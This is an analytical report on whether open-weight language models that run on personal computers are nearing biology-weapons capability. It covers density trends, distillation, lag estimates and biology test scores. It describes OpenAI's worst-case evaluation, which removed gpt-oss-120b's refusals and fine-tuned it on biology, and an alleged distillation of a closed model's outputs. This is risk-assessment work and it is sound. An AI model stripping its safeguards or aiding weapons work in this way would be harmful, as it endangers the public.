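3. They took the score of each model they wanted to assess and worked backwards through both curves, to find how large a reference model would have to be to match it after training on 1 trillion tokens.

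The researchers measured the density of 29 open-weight models, using five common tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Meta's first Llama model, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, and the best models of 2024 had densities of about 3. The record density doubled roughly every 3.3 months. The later journal version covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

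The researchers also estimated the effect of better hardware, assuming that the computing power a buyer gets for a fixed price doubles every 2.1 years. Combined with the growth in density, this shortens the doubling time from about 100 days to 88. Without any hardware progress, each doubling would therefore take only about 12 days longer.

That calculation uses computing power, but the price of memory is more relevant for a home user. After a 4.5-fold price rise, a fixed budget buys less than a quarter as much memory, which cancels slightly more than two doublings of density. If density kept doubling every 3.5 months, small models would make up the loss in about eight months.

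### How far to trust the trend

The team that discovered the densing law also makes MiniCPM, one of the two densest model families in its 2024 data. Its leading example is its own MiniCPM-1-2.4B, which matched Mistral-7B, a French model released four months earlier, with about 35% as many parameters. The team therefore had a commercial and professional reason to think density important, though that doesn't make the result wrong.

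Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that test questions leak into training text and that some developers tune their models for popular tests. Both problems tend to inflate newer models' scores, so density appears to grow faster than it does. Following only the best model at each date adds to this overstatement, because inflated scores are more likely to set the record. The researchers also warn that the growth rate depends on which tests they use.

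The reference recipe also assumes 1 trillion tokens of training text. Meta trained the first Llama on 1.4 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, and Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the growth in density to larger and cleaner training sets. Part of the growth they measure therefore comes from developers spending more on each parameter. How much a developer spent makes no difference to a person running the model at home, because the finished file is the same size, but it does affect how long the trend can continue.

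More recent data from outside the team also show small models improving quickly at reasoning. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) collected published scores for 30 open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. For models of the same size, scores rose by about 2 percentage points a month, or 24 points a year. The developers reported these scores themselves, and some of the gain may come from preparing models for the test, but it would take a lot of such preparation to explain a 24-point rise.

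### Fitting a trillion-parameter model on a gaming card

A model with 32 billion parameters fits on a 32 GB gaming card at 4 bits per parameter. To match a model with 1 trillion parameters, it would need about 31 times as much ability per parameter (1,000 ÷ 32 = 31.25), or roughly five doublings. With the same card, that would take about 17 months if ability per parameter doubles every 3.5 months, and five years if it doubles every year.

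The table repeats this calculation for other sizes. The last column shows the result if models instead stop improving and memory doubles every four years.

| Large model | Size that has to match it | Gain needed | Density doubles every 3.5 months | Density doubles every year | Only memory improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters | 32 billion (32 GB gaming card) | 31-fold | 17 months | 5 years | 20 years |
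| 1 trillion | 20 billion (16 GB laptop) | 50-fold | 20 months | 5.6 years | 23 years |
| 1 trillion | 8 billion (8 GB laptop) | 125-fold | 24 months | 7 years | 28 years |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 32 billion | 88-fold | 23 months | 6.5 years | 26 years |

With hardware improvements alone, it would probably take decades before a home computer could run a trillion-parameter model. The two density columns show a much shorter wait for a smaller model with the same capability, even when density grows at less than a third of the measured rate.

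These times are how long a small model would take to match one of today's large models. That large model will no longer be the best by then, but it is still the right comparison for weapons risk.

The calculation probably overstates the gain needed in one respect. It assumes that the large model is as dense as the best small ones, but Xiao and colleagues found that very large models are often less dense because developers cannot afford to train them as thoroughly. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, was among the strongest open-weight models of its time but not the densest. If a trillion-parameter model had half the density of the best small models, the small model would need only four doublings to match it, which would take 14 months at the faster rate.

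The reference models in the densing study had fewer than a billion parameters each, so applying its results to a trillion-parameter model is a long extrapolation. The measured trend also covers average scores on five tests, so a small model that matches a large one on average could still be much worse at the particular task a user needs.

### Why training-efficiency figures do not belong in this sum

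Other estimates of progress seem to fit the same calculation. Estimates of the yearly fall in the computing needed to train a model to a given level include threefold, sixfold, and 16- to 60-fold. The lowest covers 2012 to 2023 and counts only the first, longest stage of training. The highest covers 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages too, but it averages results that range from about twofold to nearly 30,000-fold a year, depending on the test score chosen as the target.

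These estimates describe the resources needed to make a model, whereas a home user needs to know how much memory the finished model takes up. Dividing our 31-fold gain by these rates would therefore give meaningless answers, ranging from about ten months to more than three years.

The two can move separately, because the computing needed for training is roughly:

training computation = 6 × parameters × training tokens

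If a developer reaches the same score with half the training text, training costs half as much, but the model is the same size and needs just as much memory. If the developer instead halves the number of parameters and doubles the text, training costs the same and the model needs half the memory. A developer may even spend more on training to get a smaller model, which is less efficient to train but easier to run on a laptop.

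Training efficiency does affect how many companies can afford to make a capable model. If training gets cheaper, more companies could make one, and some may publish the weights.

### How many facts fit in a parameter

The most serious challenge to the densing law concerns facts. A model can learn a general method for solving equations and apply it to many problems, so better training can pack more of that skill into the same space. But a model cannot work out the year a particular museum opened, so it has to have stored the date during training.

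*Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports that models trained on artificial facts could store at most about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even when the parameters were rounded to 8 bits. Other researchers put the limit nearer 3.6 bits. At 2 bits, a 32-billion-parameter model can hold about 8 GB of knowledge, and a trillion-parameter model about 250 GB. Better training cannot make the smaller model hold all 250 GB. Compressing a very large model to fit on a small machine can also lose knowledge, since a parameter stored in 1 bit cannot hold 2 bits of knowledge.

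Li tested whether real models behave this way. He wrote 1,400 factual questions in seven levels of obscurity and removed those whose answers a model could deduce. Many asked about the founding dates of institutions or the work of little-known computer scientists. He then compared 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If knowledge followed the densing law, models of a given size should have gained about 1.3 percentage points a month on these questions. They gained 0.13, which Li could not distinguish from zero.

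Larger models answered more of Li's questions correctly, with each tenfold increase in parameters adding about 16 percentage points, so a trillion-parameter model would score about 24 points higher than a 32-billion-parameter model. If the smaller model improved by 0.13 points a month, it would need about 15 years to close that gap. Even at 0.33 points a month, the top of Li's uncertainty range, it would need six years. If hardware stays the same, then, it comes close to setting a fixed limit on factual knowledge.

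Li works alone, and he announces the release of the full question set in one place but writes in another that it should stay private, so it is unclear whether other researchers can check his results. He also counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so his method would hide some growth in what open-weight models know if newer ones refuse more often, as newer closed models do. But his result agrees with the laboratory experiments and with SimpleQA, a separate factual test on which scores for models of a given size also barely moved.

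How much protection this gives depends on which facts a would-be attacker needs. *Physics of Language Models* estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters could in principle hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. One specialised subject takes up a tiny part of that, so a small model can learn it if the training text covers it well. But models tend to remember what many documents repeat, and small models lose the rarest facts first, so a small model may lack the little-known details that help someone rescue a failed experiment.

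A user can also supply missing facts by giving the model documents to read. Li notes that a model with access to search could score well on his questions without having stored the answers. Documents don't help with knowledge that nobody has written down, though, and a novice may not know which ones to look for. Small models are quickly getting better at general reasoning but not at recalling rare facts. The laptop argument is therefore much stronger if troubleshooting in a biology laboratory depends mostly on rare facts, but nobody has established whether it does.

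### What else could slow the trend

Density cannot keep doubling every 3.5 months for long. At that rate, it would double nearly 14 more times by the end of 2030, when Kwak expects memory to still be scarce, and so improve more than 10,000-fold. A model with fewer than 100 million parameters would then match today's trillion-parameter models. But at 2 bits per parameter, it could hold no more than 25 megabytes of facts, about as much as a few dozen books, so it is hard to believe it would match them on any test that involves knowledge.

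Training text may run short before then. The increase from 1.4 trillion tokens to 15 trillion was tenfold, and developers cannot repeat it many times with human-written text. According to Tsinghua University's account, the supply of public data can barely keep pace with demand. Developers can generate more text with existing models, but its value depends on how good those models are.

Investment also affects how fast density grows. Xiao and colleagues found that density grew 50% faster after the release of ChatGPT, when investment and the number of people working on small models both rose. They expect the trend to last for a considerable period because they expect investment to continue, so growth could slow if companies lost interest in small models. Expensive memory probably encourages growth in density, since it gives developers more reason to get good results from less memory.

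Density also does not account for the extra computing behind some of the recent gains. Small reasoning models do better on hard problems partly by writing much more, which takes time on a home computer. Xiao and colleagues suggest that future work should measure ability against the computing used for each answer instead of the number of parameters. Reasoning also does little to replace stored facts. In Li's tests, it added about 2 points on average and nothing on the most obscure questions.

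Even if growth in density slowed sharply to one doubling a year, density would still rise about 16-fold by the end of 2030. The general reasoning ability of a trillion-parameter model would then fit into about 62 billion parameters, which take up 31 GB at 4 bits each. With working memory included, that is slightly too much for today's best gaming card, but it would fit easily on a 64 GB machine that someone already owns.

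## Distilled models and how far personal computers lag

On public tests, the best models that fit on a gaming graphics card have trailed the best closed models by roughly six months to a year. The gap is this short partly because distillation lets developers of small models copy some of a large model's ability instead of developing it from scratch. Distillation mostly improves a small model's reasoning. Small models remain much further behind on rare facts and are less reliable in precise or lengthy work.

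### How distillation works

In ordinary training, a model's error, or loss, on each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that comes next in the text. The loss is zero if the model was certain and right, and it grows as p approaches zero. The text provides only one correct answer at each point.

A large model, called the teacher, can provide more than that. In one form of distillation, a smaller model, the student, learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Its loss at each point in the text is:

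loss = −Σ q(v) × log p(v)

The sum covers every token v in the vocabulary, where q(v) is the teacher's probability for that token and p(v) is the student's. The loss is smallest when p and q are the same, so training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%, while the student gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. The student's loss is about 0.60, and it would fall to its minimum of about 0.38 if the student matched the teacher exactly. Training on an ordinary sentence would teach the student only that the next word is Canberra. The teacher's probabilities also teach it that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than Melbourne, so it learns more from each example.

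Companies with closed models seldom give outsiders these full lists of probabilities. Developers can instead train the student on the teacher's written answers. They put a large number of questions to the teacher, throw away answers that are clearly wrong, and train the student to predict the rest one token at a time:

loss = −Σ log p(next token of the answer, given the question and the answer so far)

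This is the ordinary training loss, applied to text the teacher wrote. Each token carries less information than a full list of probabilities, but a reasoning model's answers can contain long worked solutions. The student learns from these to break a problem into steps, check its work and try another approach when one fails.

A closed model can also be the teacher, because anyone who can question it can collect its answers and train another model on them. Tom's Hardware reports that a joint advisory from three American security agencies in September 2026 details an allegation that Moonshot extracted data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Mozilla described the claim as "asserted, and unshown". If the claim is true, keeping a model's weights secret does not fully prevent its abilities from reaching models that anyone can download.

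### What "DeepSeek on a laptop" usually means

DeepSeek used written answers to make the small models it published alongside R1 in January 2025. It collected about 800,000 examples, mostly worked solutions R1 had produced, and trained six existing models on them, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. The six models ranged from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which DeepSeek trained further on R1's outputs. People often shorten the name to "DeepSeek-R1", which makes it sound like a compressed copy of the 671-billion-parameter model. A quantised copy of R1 would still have all of R1's parameters, whereas the distilled model has Qwen's parameters, which DeepSeek adjusted. Most of its knowledge of the world comes from Alibaba's original training, and DeepSeek mainly changed how it works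 through a problem.

Evidence about "DeepSeek" therefore needs to include the model's name. Amodei complained that DeepSeek's model refused nothing. That might or might not be true of a Qwen or Llama model trained on R1's answers, because Alibaba and Meta had trained those models to refuse some requests before DeepSeek modified them.

### A worked comparison

GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, has 198 questions with four options each, so guessing would score about 25%. The scores below come from the data behind Epoch AI's August 2025 estimate for gaming cards.

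| Model | Released | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B (Alibaba) | September 2024 | 33 billion | 47% |
| o1-mini (OpenAI, closed) | September 2024 | not public | 60% |
| o1 (OpenAI, closed) | December 2024 | not public | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | January 2025 | 33 billion | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | May 2025 | 8 billion | 61% |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B (LG) | July 2025 | 32 billion | 74% |

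Alibaba's own chat version of Qwen2.5 32B scored 47%, and the version that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers scored 62%. Both models are the same size and from the same family, so distillation probably accounts for most of the 15-point difference. The distilled model, which can run on gaming graphics cards, was level with o1-mini, released four months earlier. It was still 13 points behind o1, released seven weeks earlier.

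By May, a model a quarter of that size scored 61%, about two questions short of the larger model's 62%. At 4 bits per parameter, the larger model takes about 16 GB and the smaller one about 4 GB, so in four months the hardware needed for this level of ability went from a gaming card to a cheap laptop. Distillation explains only part of the improvement, because the 8-billion-parameter model started from Qwen3, a newer and better generation. Alibaba's own Qwen3 14B had scored 60% in April, and a 7.8-billion-parameter model that LG published in March scored 63%.

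LG's larger model scored within a point of o1 in July 2025, a little over seven months after o1's release. Someone with a gaming graphics card could now run a model about as good at these questions as the best closed model of the previous December. By then, the top score had risen to 87%, set by xAI's Grok 4.

### Why estimates of the lag differ

The capability lag is how long a given class of model takes to match a score first reached by the best model of any kind. To estimate it for models that run on gaming cards, Epoch AI fitted straight lines to the record scores of small open-weight models and to those of the best models overall. The lines were on average 7.4 months apart on GPQA Diamond, 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, and 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. On LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, the gap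 was 12.4 months. The choice of test can therefore roughly double the estimated lag for the same class of models. The small models were catching up on LM Arena, though, with scores rising by about 125 points a year, compared with 80 for the best models overall.

Most later estimates cover open-weight models of any size, including those too large for a single home computer. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 such models trailed the best model in the world by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, which also combines many tests. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The average rises to six months if the open-weight model must have the higher score.

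The rule matters for Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026. It scored 151.6 on the index, above GPT-5 (150.0, from August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, from November 2025). The margins of error are several points wide, so Kimi K2.6 may or may not have caught up with Gemini 3 Pro. If it has, its lag is months shorter.

The gap also depends on when it is measured. It is usually narrowest when a strong open-weight model comes out, and it widens until the next one. A daily average includes the time between releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the blogger yaroslavvb, instead matches each record-setting open-weight model with the first closed model to reach the same score on the Artificial Analysis index. By this method, the lag was 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai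 released in June 2026.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days it took open-weight models to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177, so any single figure for "open models" depends on which model is chosen.

Tests of particular skills tend to give longer lags. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 trailed by four to seven months on cyber-security tasks, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, on a similar set of skills in October. It also lists a lag of about seven months on a test in which models reason about assembling IKEA furniture from photos of half-built pieces.

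| Estimate | Models | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Fit on one gaming card | Three sets of test scores | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Fit on one gaming card | Votes by users | 12 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Any size | Capabilities Index | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Any size | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Any size | Cyber security | 4 to 7 months |
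| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Any size | Furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Any size | Cyber security | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Two recent large models | Earlier frontier scores | 3 and 6 months |

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that the gap widens and narrows in cycles. A closed laboratory jumps ahead with a new technique, such as training models to reason at length. Its rivals then work out what it did, partly by distilling its models, and the gap closes until the next advance. The researchers divide the history of language models into three eras and use different tests for each, because the older ones are saturated. They find that open-weight models took half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before.

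This is a better way to compare distant years than using a single test for all of them. But Cloutier and colleagues measure how long it takes to match the first closed model of an era, and by then better closed models have usually overtaken it. The time to match that first model can therefore fall from era to era while the gap to the current leader hardly shrinks. Epoch AI's average gap in fact grew slightly, from three months for 2023–2025 to four months in early 2026.

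### The lag at home in 2026

Mozilla has published both the most optimistic figure for the performance gap between open and closed models and one of the more sobering ones. In July 2026, it announced that the gap had narrowed to "just 3%". Its September update, as Tom's Hardware reports, charts the models people can run on their own hardware. The best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 52.6 on the Artificial Analysis index, 10 points below the top, and the best on one GPU (graphics processor) scored 40, 23 points below. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has called the report partly advocacy, so it had little reason to exaggerate the 23-point gap.

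That one GPU does not appear to be a consumer card. Mozilla's figure almost certainly describes Inkling-Small or a similar model. Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026) gives Inkling-Small a score of exactly 40 and reports that no open-weight model of its size or smaller scored higher at the end of July. According to Tom's Hardware, the model fits on a single Nvidia B300, a data-centre chip, and needs at least 180 GB of memory. A gaming card has at most 32 GB.

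Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, reported in mid-August that a model small enough for a gaming card had scored 52, one point behind GLM-5.2 and the latest DeepSeek V4 Pro, which have 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. This conflicts with Mozilla's data, which runs to 1 September and suggests that the best model on a gaming card would score below 40.

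A change in the index does not seem to explain the conflict, which is over 12 points. GLM-5.2's score rose only two points, from 51 in July to 53 by Willison's account. Most likely, Mozilla's chart left out Qwen 3.8 27B. If so, a gaming card in August 2026 could run a model about 11 points below the top score and nearly as good on this index as the best model Mozilla listed for a whole server.

These scores also give a rough estimate of how far home computers lag. yaroslavvb matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in early March 2026. Qwen 3.8 27B scored a point lower than GLM-5.2 in mid-August, so it was at least five months behind. An earlier small model had a longer lag on a different index. Epoch AI gives Qwen 3.5 Flash a score of 144.9 and lists it as the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model from February 2026. OpenAI's o3 had reached 147.3 ten months earlier. Neither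 estimate is precise, but together they suggest that the lag is still roughly the six to twelve months estimated in August 2025.

How far personal computers lag depends on what the person wants the model to do. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, says personal hardware lags by years. On the tests above, that is too long even for a cheap laptop, since the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model of May 2025 matched o1-mini about eight months after o1-mini's release. His estimate is much more plausible for knowledge of obscure facts, where, by Li's figures, a 32-billion-parameter model would need about 15 years to match a trillion-parameter one. It would also be right for someone who wants to run the largest open-weight models themselves.

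The size of model that fits on a graphics card also depends on assumptions. Epoch AI estimated that a 32 GB card can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters, but allowed for only 8,000 tokens of text. A reasoning model can write 20,000 tokens for one answer, which would lower the limit to about 25 billion parameters by Epoch's memory figures. The estimate may also be too low, because Epoch counted only models that fit entirely on the card. It did so because moving part of a model elsewhere used to make it very slow. Hackaday's *AI On Your Gaming PC* (2026) describes Strata, a program that keeps a mixture-of-experts model's most used experts on the graphics card and the rest in ordinary memory. Its developer says it runs a 125-billion-parameter Qwen model on a 12 GB card at 50 to 90 tokens a second, which is faster than people read.

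Home users may not need to wait for long reasoning either. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in April that Qwen3.5 27B scored 37 with reasoning off, five points lower than with it on, and wrote a quarter as many tokens. According to Artificial Analysis, small models with reasoning off now match the scores that the best reasoning models got less than a year earlier.

### Whether developers tune small models to the tests

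Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open-weight models to particular tests, so the real lag may be somewhat longer than measured. It adds that open-weight models of all sizes tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers cannot see. This is a good reason to doubt that a 27-billion-parameter model is really as capable as one with 1.7 trillion, even if Willison is right to call it "truly astonishing".

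The effect of tuning is hard to measure. On questions about furniture assembly, which developers are unlikely to have prepared for, open-weight models were about seven months behind instead of four. Measured by users' votes, small models lagged by 12 months instead of six or seven. Both differences could come from tuning, or from real weaknesses in understanding pictures and holding a conversation. Even if tuning explains both differences entirely, accounting for it would add only months to the lag.

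Closed laboratories sometimes withhold their best models for safety or commercial reasons, and outsiders cannot include those models in comparisons. This is another reason the measured lags are probably shorter than the true gap between open-weight models and the best in existence. The difference matters little for weapons risk, which depends on what the downloadable model can do.

### What small models lose

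Thinking Machines' two Inkling models give an unusually clean comparison, since the same company released them two weeks apart. The larger has 975 billion parameters and the smaller has 276 billion, too many for a gaming card but less than a third as many. These are the scores that Artificial Analysis reports:

| Test | Inkling (975 billion) | Inkling-Small (276 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 41 | 40 |
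| GPQA Diamond (science) | 87% | 89% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 30% | 32% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 46% | 49% |
| AA-Omniscience (recall of facts) | 40% | 31% |
| τ³-Banking (acting as a customer-service agent) | 24% | 15% |

The smaller model is as good as the larger one, or slightly better, at reasoning and programming, but it stores fewer facts, which Artificial Analysis calls typical of models with fewer parameters. This fits the evidence that each parameter can store only a limited amount of knowledge. The loss barely lowers the overall index, so two models with nearly equal averages can differ a lot in factual knowledge.

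A model that doesn't know a fact can say so or make up an answer. On the fact test, Inkling-Small gave wrong answers to 57% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, and Inkling to 63%. Out of every 100 questions, Inkling-Small therefore answered 31 correctly and about 39 wrongly, and left about 30 unanswered. Inkling answered 40 correctly and about 38 wrongly. The two models gave wrong answers about equally often, but an answer from Inkling-Small was more likely to be wrong (56% against 49%).

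Hackaday's writer had a similar experience with the 125-billion-parameter Qwen model. When asked about Hackaday itself, the model got much right but confused who had founded the site and who wrote for it. Letting it reason for longer mostly moved "its confusion to different facts". The model was better at finding faults in code.

Reliability is a separate problem. Lasn (2026), in *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026*, ran three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on a laptop with 36 GB of memory and scored them on up to 138 checks. They passed nearly all the routine ones, such as pulling data out of sentences. The smallest, which suits a 16 GB laptop, failed at least half of the six tasks that required exact text-matching patterns and answered seven to nine of 12 arithmetic and logic questions correctly. Reasoning usually helped but sometimes made results worse. For example, the largest model wrote ten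 working functions out of ten in 51 seconds without reasoning, but only five in 14 minutes with it. This is one person's test with a handful of checks in each category, so it is better evidence of the kinds of mistakes to expect than of how often they happen.

Small errors add up in long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish the task 37% of the time, while one that is right 98% of the time would finish only 13% of the time. The two models would be hard to tell apart on a short test. In Lasn's six checks of multi-step agent work, the smallest Gemma passed three without reasoning and five with it.

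Large open-weight models show some of the same weakness. AISI found GLM-5.2 about level with a closed model from four months earlier on narrow cyber tasks, but only with one from seven months earlier on longer exercises. Mozilla analyzed METR's data on the length of task a model can complete and got a conflicting result. According to Tom's Hardware, it found a gap of 4.4 months and that open-weight models are improving faster than closed ones. Inkling-Small did worse than its larger version as a banking agent, but passed about as many checks on long office tasks in fewer than half as many turns. Long tasks are probably harder for small models, but how much harder varies a lot by type of task.

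### Whether web search makes up for missing facts

Small models reason well for their size but recall facts badly, so web search looks like the ideal addition. Lasn asked each Gemma model five questions about a long file, and all the models, including the smallest, answered at least four correctly. The test was very small, but it suggests that a laptop model can use a document once it has one.

Finding the document is harder. Someone whose experiment has failed has to suspect a cause before they can search for it, and experts often do this by remembering an odd case from years ago. A model that never stored such cases may not produce the right search query. It may also lack the background knowledge to choose between two pages that disagree.

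Search also weakens the main reason to worry about a model on a home computer, which is that people can use it privately. The model's answers stay on the computer, but its searches go to outside companies. People who want complete privacy have to do without live search, and then they can't supply the facts the model lacks unless they already have the right documents.

No published trial has compared a small model with and without search as an adviser in a biology laboratory. Search probably makes up for most of a small model's gaps on well-documented subjects, but much less of its weakness in troubleshooting.

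### Which losses matter for uplift

In the 2025 laboratory trial, even the best closed models often gave incorrect advice, which novices are poorly equipped to spot. A trained biologist would catch and ignore many of the mistakes, so a small model's unreliability is less of a safeguard against people with relevant skills than against novices.

Facts missing from a model matter most when the work goes wrong in unusual ways. The trials so far do not show how often a would-be attacker would encounter rare faults rather than common ones.

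In a laboratory, a person carries the project forward and can ask the model one question at a time, so the model's weakness in long tasks matters less there than it would in long, unattended computer work, such as running biological software.

The usual figures for how far models on personal computers lag behind the frontier probably understate the gap for novices. Small models are closest to the frontier in general reasoning and furthest from it in accuracy and detailed knowledge, which novices depend on. The figures are a better guide for trained people.

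The danger depends on the level a model has reached as well as on the lag. Claude Opus 4, the model for which Anthropic first said it could not rule out significant help with biological weapons, scores 143.4 on Epoch AI's index. Qwen 3.5 Flash, a 35-billion-parameter model from February 2026, scores 144.9, which is about the same given the margins of error. At 4 bits per parameter, a model of that size fits on a gaming card. These scores do not show that the Qwen model could give the help Anthropic feared, because the index measures general ability and includes no test of weapons knowledge. But the Qwen model's general score is too high to rule that out.

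## What tests of open-weight models have found

Several open-weight models now score well above human experts on written biology tests. Some of them can run on a personal computer, though usually an expensive one. Researchers have published far less about the small models that run on an ordinary laptop or gaming graphics card, which are the ones people usually mean when they say a model run at home cannot help build a weapon.

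The table lists the main models in these tests. The memory figures are based on 4 bits per parameter, except the one for Kimi K3, which is the size of Moonshot's published file. Beam comes from the American company Reflection, and Apertus from a group of Swiss universities and research centres.

| Model | Parameters | Memory | Smallest personal computer that holds it | What the tests covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
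| Apertus 1.5 8B | 8 billion | 4 GB | Cheap laptop (8 GB) | Multiple-choice questions, and a manual test that left out biology |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 11 GB | Ordinary laptop (16 GB) | Refusals |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 70 billion | 35 GB | Laptop with 48 GB | Same as the 8B model |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 59 GB | Laptop with 128 GB | Biology and refusals |
| Beam | 501 billion | 251 GB | Mac Studio with 512 GB | Biology, refusals and a trial with novices |
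| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 377 GB | Mac Studio with 512 GB | Biology and refusals |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,560 GB | None | Biology, refusals and a trial with novices |

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tested how capable a skilled, well-funded outsider could make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They assumed the outsider had a computing budget of at least a million dollars and could train an existing model further but not build one of that quality from scratch. They made a version that no longer refused requests, trained it on biology problems and web browsing, and compared it with a version of o3 that also did not refuse.

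On OpenAI's four internal tests, the trained model scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower than o3 on the other three. It was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions, even after extra training in that skill.

OpenAI also ran four outside tests with SecureBio, on which the trained model did about as well as o3 on average. The paper's summary mentions only that gpt-oss underperforms o3, which is true of OpenAI's own tests but not of SecureBio's. By then, OpenAI had begun treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" risk in biology. Because o3 was below that level, a score below o3 put gpt-oss below it too, but the study does not show how far below it o3 was.

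Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss added little to what people could already download. They gave gpt-oss special training but tested the DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models without it, so those models could have scored higher with the same training. The models already in circulation were therefore probably more capable than their scores suggest, and gpt-oss added even less than the comparison implied, which makes its release look more defensible.

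Wallace and colleagues tried asking a model the same question many times and taking the most common answer, but this did not improve scores on the two biology tests where they tried it. At least with this technique, people with slow computers cannot make up for having a weaker model by running it longer.

These results are now 16 months old. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scores higher than o3 on Epoch AI's general index. OpenAI's finding still holds for gpt-oss-120b, but it may not hold for newer models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identified no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported this kind of test before release.

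### How newer models score in biology

In November 2026, Reflection published biology scores for 13 open-weight models in the *Beam Model Technical Report*. SecureBio wrote the tests, but Reflection ran them itself on its own model and its competitors' models.

| Test | Expert reference | Beam | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33% | 48.5% (8th of 13) | Kimi K3, 59.3% |
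| Advanced research problems | 14% | 37.9% (8th) | Kimi K3, 47.9% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text questions | 21.1% | 52% (joint 3rd) | GLM-5.2, 56.4% |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 31% | 61% (1st) | Beam, 61% |

For virology, the expert reference is the experts' average score. For the other tests, it is a score that SecureBio says is higher than the typical expert's. On the molecular biology and human pathogen tests, experts answered only questions in their own fields, while the models answered every question, which makes the models' lead more impressive.

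GLM-5.2 scored highest on the virology questions. A 4-bit copy of either GLM-5.2 or Beam would fit on a 512 GB Mac Studio. Kimi K3, which is too large for any single personal computer, scored 50.5%, about six points below GLM-5.2, despite having almost four times as many parameters. A 4-bit copy of GLM-5.2 might score slightly lower than the version Reflection tested, but its score would have to drop 35 points to reach the experts' average.

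One of the 13 models, gpt-oss-120b, fits on a much cheaper machine, a 128 GB laptop. All 13 scored at least 43% on molecular biology and at least 48% on human pathogens, so this model also scored higher than the typical expert on both tests. If premise 2 means that no model with expert-level scores in biology fits on a personal computer, it is false.

Open-weight models also do well at biology tasks that involve using software. *ABC-Bench* (2026) gave models and people three computer tasks, including programming a laboratory robot. Every model did better than the median human, including the open-weight Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. People's average scores on the tasks ranged from 20% to 33%, but only 9 to 13 people attempted each task, and some of their errors were in programming rather than biology.

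Reflection tested 13 models on two of these tasks, and Beam ranked 11th on both. On one task, 11 of the models solved all ten problems at least once in three attempts. A computer marked the answers against a set of written rules, and nobody checked whether the answers would work in a laboratory.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* includes only one test of chemical knowledge, a set of four-option questions on which guessing would score 25%. The models scored between 58.6% and 78.2%, with GLM-5.3 highest and Beam at 62.4%. Reflection describes Beam's chemical knowledge as at the level of general, publicly available science.

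### A trial with twenty novices

Reflection also tested whether Beam would help people more than Kimi K3 does. It recruited 20 people with no scientific or technical background and no education beyond an undergraduate degree. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. They had five hours to write a laboratory plan involving a dangerous virus, with their assigned model as their only source. An expert marked the plans against 14 weighted criteria.

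Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The average score was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but one person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift.

The trial cannot support that conclusion because it compared two models and had no group without AI. The scores of zero suggest that most people with no background get very little from five hours with either model. That fits the other evidence on novices, although the participants had less time than in Anthropic's trial and could not search the web.

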